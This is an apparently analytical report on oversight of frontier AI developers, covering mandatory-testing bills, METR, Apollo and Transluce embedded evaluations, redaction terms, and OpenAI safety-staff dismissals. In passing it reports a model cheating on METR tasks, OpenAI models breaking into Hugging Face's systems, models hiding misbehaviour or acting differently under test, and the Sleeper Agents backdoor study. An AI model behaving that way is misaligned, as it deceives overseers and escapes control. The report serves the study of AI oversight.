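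Competition gives developers a reason to accept mandatory testing. A company that volunteers for four weeks of testing may fall four weeks behind its rivals, but it loses no ground if they all have to wait. This may partly explain why Amodei wants outside access to be compulsory at Anthropic's competitors and why OpenAI backed the original FRONTIER Act. Developers may still resist strict terms. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than that act and would arguably make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were.

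Compulsory access looks worth the risk to goodwill, provided the testers have enough staff to use it. CAISI could not keep skilled evaluators inside several large companies on $15 million a year. A draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million.

Even the strongest of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a timing problem. It would almost immediately give the commerce secretary the power to halt a model by emergency order, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. At the current pace, a leading developer would release about nine models in that time. If evaluators started work only at the end of that period, the secretary would until then have to decide when to use the emergency power based mainly on what the companies chose to share.

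## Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Government testers mostly see a model shortly before its release, whereas embedded evaluators can also study how a company trains its models and how its staff use them. Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators this kind of access in September 2026. By then METR had dealt with both companies for more than three years, on terms that varied by assignment.

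### METR's first tests

METR started as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit Paul Christiano founded. Its first published tests, in March 2023, covered GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic provided the models under non-disclosure agreements. METR later said these pilot tests should not be called audits because it lacked enough access to evaluate the models properly.

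By September 2026, METR had published 15 reports on what particular models could do, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models, whose developers were not involved. METR can test a released model without anyone's permission, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model or records of what its models have done inside the company.

METR refuses donations even from the staff of the leading AI companies, but it accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for model use. A company could threaten to stop supplying them, but the threat would probably be weak because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and could buy much of what it now gets free. However, it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

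The companies' confidentiality terms affected what METR published. After METR released its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted, including details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI. He said none of it affected the conclusions. Readers could not check this, though they knew what types of material were missing.

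In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models carried a very low risk of sabotage, instead of testing the models again. Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR accepted many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it admitted that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. The following March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) made a similar assessment and also described Anthropic's five redactions.

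### From three weeks at Anthropic to six days at OpenAI

METR began sending people into the companies in 2026. In the first visit, the three-week trial at Anthropic, one researcher attacked some of the company's monitoring systems. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, later spent three weeks doing similar work at OpenAI. Both visits revealed new weaknesses in internal safeguards, according to METR's *Updates*. The companies had good reason to welcome this, because they could fix the weaknesses before an attacker found them.

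In a larger exercise that spring, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start to operate outside their developers' control. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. The companies had to approve any disclosure of non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control. METR said the report noted every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

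METR accepted much weaker terms a month later, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. This was the report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve. In a footnote, METR explained that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for confidential information, and that it had not changed any conclusions or softened any wording as a result. METR added that, under the contract, it could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

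METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been alarming and not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion based on them. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

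After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, METR's investigators had six days on site at OpenAI and could not query the model involved. A government institute needs about that long to run automated tests on a model that is behaving normally. METR still spoke publicly about the incident after investigating it, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on it to the US Senate at the end of September.

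METR's freedom to publish did not grow steadily with its access. The four companies in the spring exercise had less power over METR's text than OpenAI had in June, when METR was mostly questioning a model from outside. METR negotiated each assignment separately, and a company could ask for tighter terms than it had accepted before.

### What METR left out

METR acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that wanting to keep good working relationships had affected the process. A participating company could withdraw from the exercise silently, and METR omitted some unflattering claims from the report.

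Letting companies leave silently is easier to defend. This was a pilot that no law required anyone to join, and four of the most important developers joined. Some might have refused if leaving early would have been publicized. But the option makes the results harder to interpret. If a fifth company had seen a damaging draft and left, the published report would have looked the same, and readers would not have known that the sample was skewed toward companies with better results.

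The omitted claims are more troubling, because a claim can be unflattering without revealing a trade secret. In terms of the worked example, METR found something and chose not to act on it. Readers cannot tell whether the omissions were trivial. METR deserves credit for disclosing the omissions, and few of the overseers in the earlier cases were as open. The New York Fed, for example, kept Beim's criticism secret until a commission posted it online.

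METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence on the other side. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's account of the risks from automated AI research because the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR (2026) updated its review to reflect them, then published both versions and advised readers to rely on the original. Anthropic had a chance to improve its report, but the original criticism stayed public.

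METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, was harsher. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims their developer did not intend). METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

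A captured evaluator would be unlikely to have volunteered that last point. METR used its privileged access to tell readers that the secret evidence was worse than the public evidence, which is what they need from someone who has seen both. It published the review five days after Anthropic announced that it was giving METR more access. The criticism evidently did not end the relationship, since METR published two more assessments of the company on 5 November.

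Anthropic could accept this review, though, because METR agreed that the risk was low. A finding that the risk was high, or that Anthropic should stop training a model, would have been a much harder test of the arrangement. METR has not yet published such a finding about a company that was hosting it.

### The September pledges and the argument about publication

Amodei's pledge in September 2026, which Gyges quoted in full, covered more than access to finished models. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes". Amodei also said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and days later the company said they should have "editorial independence".

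On 22 September, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. Under one principle, the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers routinely give software companies such a delay, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A delay makes less sense for a problem that can't be fixed, such as a broken safety commitment. A long enough delay would also let a company release a model before the public heard about its faults.

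By October, negotiations over publication had become difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

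Companies have reason to fear that their secrets will leak through evaluators. An evaluator who knows how one company trains its models could help its competitors without meaning to, and small research groups may be easier to steal from than the developers. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR also accepts that companies need to check reports for secrets before publication and will share more technical detail with an outsider who can keep it private.

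The proposed remedies would have considerable drawbacks for the evaluators. An engineer is unlikely to mention a concern to them while another employee takes notes. A rule against working at two developers at once would be more practical if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations, since METR had work at both companies that autumn and few others could replace it.

A harder problem is that what companies consider crucial intellectual property overlaps with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, according to another person who spoke to Reuters. For instance, the amount of computing power a company uses for training would interest any competitor, but it is also part of the evidence on how fast the company's models are improving. Even narrow redaction rules do not help much if they cover this kind of evidence.

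### Anthropic's terms and the first report under them

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two days after the Reuters story, announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the unpublished information and share their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and with Accenture, which it pays. It was in early talks with Hugging Face.

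*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes more of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks in the offices, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up any right to veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of how its models are designed. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified.

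These are good terms, but they may not settle the matter. METR wrote in its 5 November assessment that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than a few narrow categories. This is probably because the assessment began on 12 August, before Amodei's pledge, under an older agreement. If so, nobody has yet seen how much Anthropic will redact under the new agreement.

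METR spent eleven weeks assessing how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

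Anthropic's redactions leave outsiders little chance of checking this. METR's main statistical analysis gave a rate 1.9 times the historical one, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, and reasonable alternative methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts might well have interpreted it differently, but nobody can find out unless Anthropic gives such a group access to the evidence.

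A British parliamentary committee asked for the missing evidence on 27 November, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that the information was commercially very sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting the case against publishing trade secrets but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

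Byrne's argument is stronger. The need to keep information from competitors doesn't justify withholding it from legislators who promise not to publish it. Anthropic could fairly reply that committees sometimes leak and that few MPs could interpret the data, but it could meet both objections by letting a technical adviser read the report in its London office. When a company chooses both the evaluator and everyone who may check the evaluator's work, outsiders have to trust the company a lot.

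White called METR's findings serious and did not dispute them. She also wrote that Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps towards the principles in Amodei's latest essay, which include a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. METR's report may have encouraged this, but the timing is weak evidence, because Amodei had already called for slower development in September, two months before the report came out.

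### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations it chose have quite different jobs.

METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run, and can examine intermediate versions of the model and records of its behaviour. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

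Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz rightly thought this looked a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but a firm that reports mainly to the company's own researchers does little to oversee the company. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused.

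Apollo Research has the most ambitious assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models secretly work against their developers. They will test four claims: that training does not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened when OpenAI's staff use the models, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

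Apollo faces much stricter rules on talking to staff at OpenAI than METR does at Anthropic. OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo cannot report even what an approved employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that affects its conclusions.

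It is sensible and fair not to base a report only on an engineer's casual remark, which may be wrong. Safety directors at coal mines pointed inspectors to files that proved their complaints, and Apollo could use a tip in the same way if it has access to the right files. The rule about unapproved employees is much worse. A worried engineer who knows that Apollo must tell the company before they can talk properly will probably not come forward. Japanese officials similarly gave Kei Sugaoka's name to TEPCO.

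Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the clearest account of what an evaluator gave up. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to study the company's internal alignment tests, with access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. It wrote that none of this was comparable to employee-level access.

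Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. This second restriction excludes some of the most important cases, because a company may use an internal model for months before releasing it, or never release it. If Transluce found such a model deceiving its developers, it could not publish that result.

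Transluce reports its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions there directly. Charnock and colleagues recommended a route to the board for this purpose. The committee can act on a report that nobody else sees, but the public would not know if it did nothing.

The pledges and the terms differ most on access to staff and on how long the evaluators stay.

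| | September pledges | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access; Amodei's pledge included training and incidents | Much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Four claims, tested with selected models and records | OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of models |
| Length | "Ongoing" in Amodei's pledge | Under way since October | Four months | Six weeks |
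| Redaction | No editorial control (Amodei); "editorial independence" (OpenAI) | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Staff interviews | What an employee could learn from colleagues, if taken literally | Staff may talk as they would to colleagues | Approved staff; OpenAI confirms what they say or Apollo proves it | Not among the published terms |

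On these terms, Anthropic has come fairly close to keeping Amodei's promise, but OpenAI has not kept Altman's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list.

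Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but noticed that OpenAI presented it as its way of meeting the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which made it look as though the company was retreating from the pledge. He hoped the pilots would lead to something stronger. OpenAI's promise to deepen the relationships and its plan for a fuller assessment with Transluce in early 2027 fit that hope, but neither commits the company to employee-like access by any date.

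The narrower scope may already be limiting what Apollo can find. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI's restrictions could leave it unable to determine whether the models might act against users, or whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain such limits publicly, and it used that right within three weeks. Readers of its final reports will at least know that a finding of no subversion may only mean that Apollo lacked the access to detect it.

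### Should anyone rely on embedded evaluators?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside AI companies. It says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and habits as on the model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR had given a related reason in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model's misbehaviour was at least visible, but a later model that seemed to misbehave much less might have learned to hide it. Evaluators could not tell whether it had from the later model alone, but they might if they had followed its training.

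Charnock and colleagues reached the same conclusion because evaluators need knowledge that only insiders have. The record so far supports them. Evaluators on short visits to Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses that the companies had missed, and METR used evidence that the public version left out to judge that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. Apollo and METR want more of this work and would benefit from it, but these findings do not depend on their opinion of embedding.

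None of this persuaded Gyges to treat METR as a check on Anthropic. Besides the social ties and the lack of authority, he thought METR was too small for the job. Its November assessment occupied two and a half people for eleven weeks, or 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week, and covered a single question. By comparison, an American nuclear site with two reactors still gets roughly 1,250 hours of routine inspection a year after the recent cuts.

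Gyges went further and wrote that offering METR as a meaningful check looked like an attempt to evade oversight and to sabotage it in general. He published this in mid-September, before METR's most critical review of Anthropic, and that review makes his accusation harder to defend. His narrower point about authority still stands, because METR told Anthropic and the public that the company's case was inadequate, but Anthropic decided what to do about it.

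The evaluators largely agree with him. METR did not want anyone to rely on its GPT-5.6 Sol report as formal accountability, and Transluce wrote that embedded assessments cannot replace other kinds of oversight and transparency. The danger is that others will treat them as a replacement anyway. A company can truthfully announce that independent experts are working in its offices, and most people who hear this will never read the terms of the arrangement.

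Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of evaluator away from the company, to address a different weakness. METR's example shows that an unpaid evaluator can be critical, but Kalkar and colleagues' concern remains because a company can reward an evaluator with access as well as money. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models needs access from the few companies that have them. OpenAI chose all four of its assessors, approves Transluce's individual staff members, and decides each request for more access.

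The timing of the Transluce pilot illustrates this pressure. The six-week pilot ends in mid-January 2027, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a larger assessment early in the year, with broader and deeper access. They have not yet settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its verdict on OpenAI's safety tests while negotiating with OpenAI for further access. Its staff may well write the same report regardless, but a contract that set the terms of the second assessment before the first began would have spared them the temptation to soften it.

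## Safety teams employed by the AI companies

Transluce could lose a follow-up contract if it criticises OpenAI, but a safety researcher employed by OpenAI could lose a salary, a large shareholding and a career. Yet these employees are often the first to learn that something is wrong. The White House Accord also relies on internal safety teams, which six developers have until 31 December to set up.

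### What insiders see first

An employee can notice a problem while a model is still in training, look up what changed that week and ask the engineer responsible what a strange result means. For example, safety staff often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs that it is cheating or deceiving someone. This became harder with OpenAI's Astra models. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI until October 2026, worked on finding out why, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety bodies. An outsider who saw only the models' answers would not have known that their reasoning had become harder to check.

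Two OpenAI employees also warned executives about the weakness behind the Hugging Face break-in months before it happened. They said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats described this exchange in a letter to Sam Altman, citing The New York Times. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

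OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the break-in, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. An incident is easier to catch once engineers have studied it, so better monitoring in July might have done less. But the two employees seem to have found a real fault and reported it to people who could have fixed it.

### What they risk by objecting

Competition for staff in 2025 pushed the pay of the most sought-after AI researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Most safety staff earn far less, but developers usually pay them partly in shares that vest over several years. Staff who resign or are fired normally forfeit their unvested shares.

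Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although he said his shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the practice, Altman said he was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

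Managers can also discourage objections by delaying a promotion or leaving someone out of meetings. The employee can rarely prove the reason, and colleagues may conclude that objecting would hurt their careers too. Beim found that examiners at the New York Fed, who had no shares to lose, were still afraid to contradict their bosses.

Researchers have some power because developers cannot easily replace them. International Business Times, citing Axios, linked their influence to a decision by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to drop plans for another $25 million in political spending. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI, and a company would find it much harder to fire that many people than a single critic.

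Staff do not always use this power in favour of caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many had a financial reason to want him back, because they would soon be able to sell shares at a high price. He returned within days. Kokotajlo recalled in an interview with Fortune (2024) that three directors who focused on safety lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not use it when nearly all of the staff opposed the decision.

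### Who can stop a release

Many safety employees do research, such as looking for ways to detect deception, and have no formal say over any particular product. Others test a model before release and advise executives on whether it is ready, but only a few executives and directors can stop the release.

Executives may choose a launch date before their safety advisers weigh in. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had to squeeze the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

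Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. He understands the models very well but also helps build them.

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees, who advise the company's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The leaders can reject the advice, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can overrule them and halt a release. OpenAI confirmed this power in a 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and does not manage any of OpenAI's products.

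When a model reaches a level of ability that Google DeepMind considers potentially dangerous, its staff write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal council must accept the argument before a general release. The councils Google has named for this work consist of its own senior people, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads one.

OpenAI's arrangement looks the strongest on paper because the committee's members don't need a successful launch to get promoted. But they rely on OpenAI's staff to tell them what is wrong with a model. A director who meets executives every few weeks could easily miss a problem that a junior researcher has noticed, unless the researcher feels safe reporting it.

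### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which needed a great deal of computing power to test its methods on large models.

OpenAI's promise of computing power for its safety team had no yearly schedule, so the company could give the team little at first and still claim that more was coming. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

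OpenAI then reorganised its safety work several times. It closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage later led work on AI assurance levels for auditors. A Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months. The Next Web called it the successor to Superalignment, but its job was to promote the company's stated mission of making AI benefit everyone, not to experiment on controlling models. OpenAI disbanded it early in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, also left in 2026, and OpenAI merged safety into its research organisation.

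OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that the two accounts agree on much of the new arrangement.

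One good reason to spread safety staff across research teams is that they can see problems earlier and fix them before a model is finished. A separate team may receive a nearly complete model and be under pressure to approve its launch. But as Constantin pointed out, when safety staff are spread out, no single team has the whole picture. At Davis-Besse, several people saw rust, leaks and clogged filters, but nobody connected these signs in time. An embedded safety researcher may also report to a manager whose main job is to deliver the model.

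A reorganisation doesn't prove that a company cares less about safety, and a team's name is a poor guide to its influence. In 2024 Kokotajlo made a more specific complaint about OpenAI, describing a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of very capable AI. He said communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what could be published. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

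### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni had also worked on it, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The firings therefore raised the question of how freely safety staff could talk to outside evaluators.

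OpenAI said the three safety team members it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (Huo Jingnan, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

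The researchers said OpenAI had given them more specific reasons in private. Korbak said managers told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

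Wang's case seems different. She said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the joint letter, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. Redwood had worked with METR to investigate the break-in. A company can't check what its employees shared if the messages have been deleted, so it could reasonably ban the setting for work. But many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and having it on doesn't prove that anyone gave away a secret.

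The letter is consistent with an honest disagreement about the rules. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak had tried to follow them "as they then stood", and Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them with outsiders and had kept his managers informed. OpenAI may have thought some of what remained was confidential. It could have cleared up much of the confusion by giving Korbak and Balesni each a written explanation, without publishing anything about them.

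A similar dispute followed two earlier dismissals. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shown three outside researchers a document on future safety measures after checking it for anything sensitive. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. As in Carmen Segarra's case at the New York Fed, outsiders cannot tell whether the employer punished a critic or dismissed someone for an ordinary breach of the rules.

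Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in that claim, and nobody has measured how many people have kept quiet. It is still plausible, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will hold back more than the rules require. OpenAI replied in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to embed outside assessors, keep models monitorable, and let safety staff work openly with outside experts.

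The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR in November. Its agreement with Apollo is less reassuring, because Apollo may speak freely only to employees on an approved list. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the assessors' conditions unacceptable.

### Anthropic's stress-testing team

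A company can make objecting less risky for employees by assigning some of them to do it. In January 2024 Anthropic introduced an Alignment Stress-Testing team, led by Evan Hubinger, to look for ways the company's safety methods could fail.

The team's first large experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training then failed to remove this behaviour from the largest models. One method, which rewarded the models for behaving well on prompts designed to bring out the fault, taught them to hide it better. Anthropic published the results even though they cast doubt on methods it used. The researchers had put the fault there deliberately, so the experiment could not show how likely a model was to develop one by accident.

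The team later reviewed the sabotage risk report that METR assessed in October 2025. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but questioned parts of the argument for it. Anthropic published the two reviews together, so readers could compare the internal review with METR's external one.

The review did not affect the release of the models, which customers had been using for months. Publishing an internal review is still useful, because it makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody told them about a weak argument. As with METR's reviews, nobody outside Anthropic knows what would happen if the team concluded that a profitable model was unsafe.

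### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Some of Boeing's engineers have an even more awkward role, because they check the company's aircraft on behalf of the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot examine every part of a new airliner itself, so it lets these engineers approve much of the design. The FAA used to choose them and deal with them directly, but by the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

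Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. A House committee reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. According to the committee, some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

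The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the silence about MCAS. The FAA's oversight was also limited, with about 42 people supervising some 1,500 Boeing employees.

Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020. The FAA must now individually approve new engineers who act on its behalf and assign them FAA advisers, and the engineers have a right to talk to the agency directly. Managers who interfere with the engineers' work can face civil penalties. The law also gave whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

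The reforms did not remove all the pressure. An expert panel required by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. An AI developer that promised its safety staff direct access to the board would have the same problem if their ordinary managers still set their pay.

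The Boeing engineers at least had a regulator with the power to act on what they found, but safety staff at American AI developers have no such regulator.

### What banks called effective challenge

In 2011, American bank regulators usefully described what internal critics need. Banks use mathematical models to estimate, for example, how much a portfolio of loans might lose, and a flawed model can cost billions. The Federal Reserve and the OCC asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get the model changed.

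Effective challenge required three things:

- Competence, so that the critics understood the model well enough to find its faults.
- Incentives to criticise, which meant separating critics from the model's builders and not paying them in ways that discouraged objections.
- Influence, which came from formal authority, standing within the bank and the support of senior managers.

Most AI safety researchers are easily competent enough to spot problems, but owning company shares may make them less willing to raise them, because a delayed launch may lower the shares' value. To reduce this conflict, a developer could pay its release advisers mainly in cash or have a board committee set their bonuses. The advisers' influence still depends heavily on the executives. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring were able to spot the problem and willing to raise it, but the company kept to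 its launch schedule.

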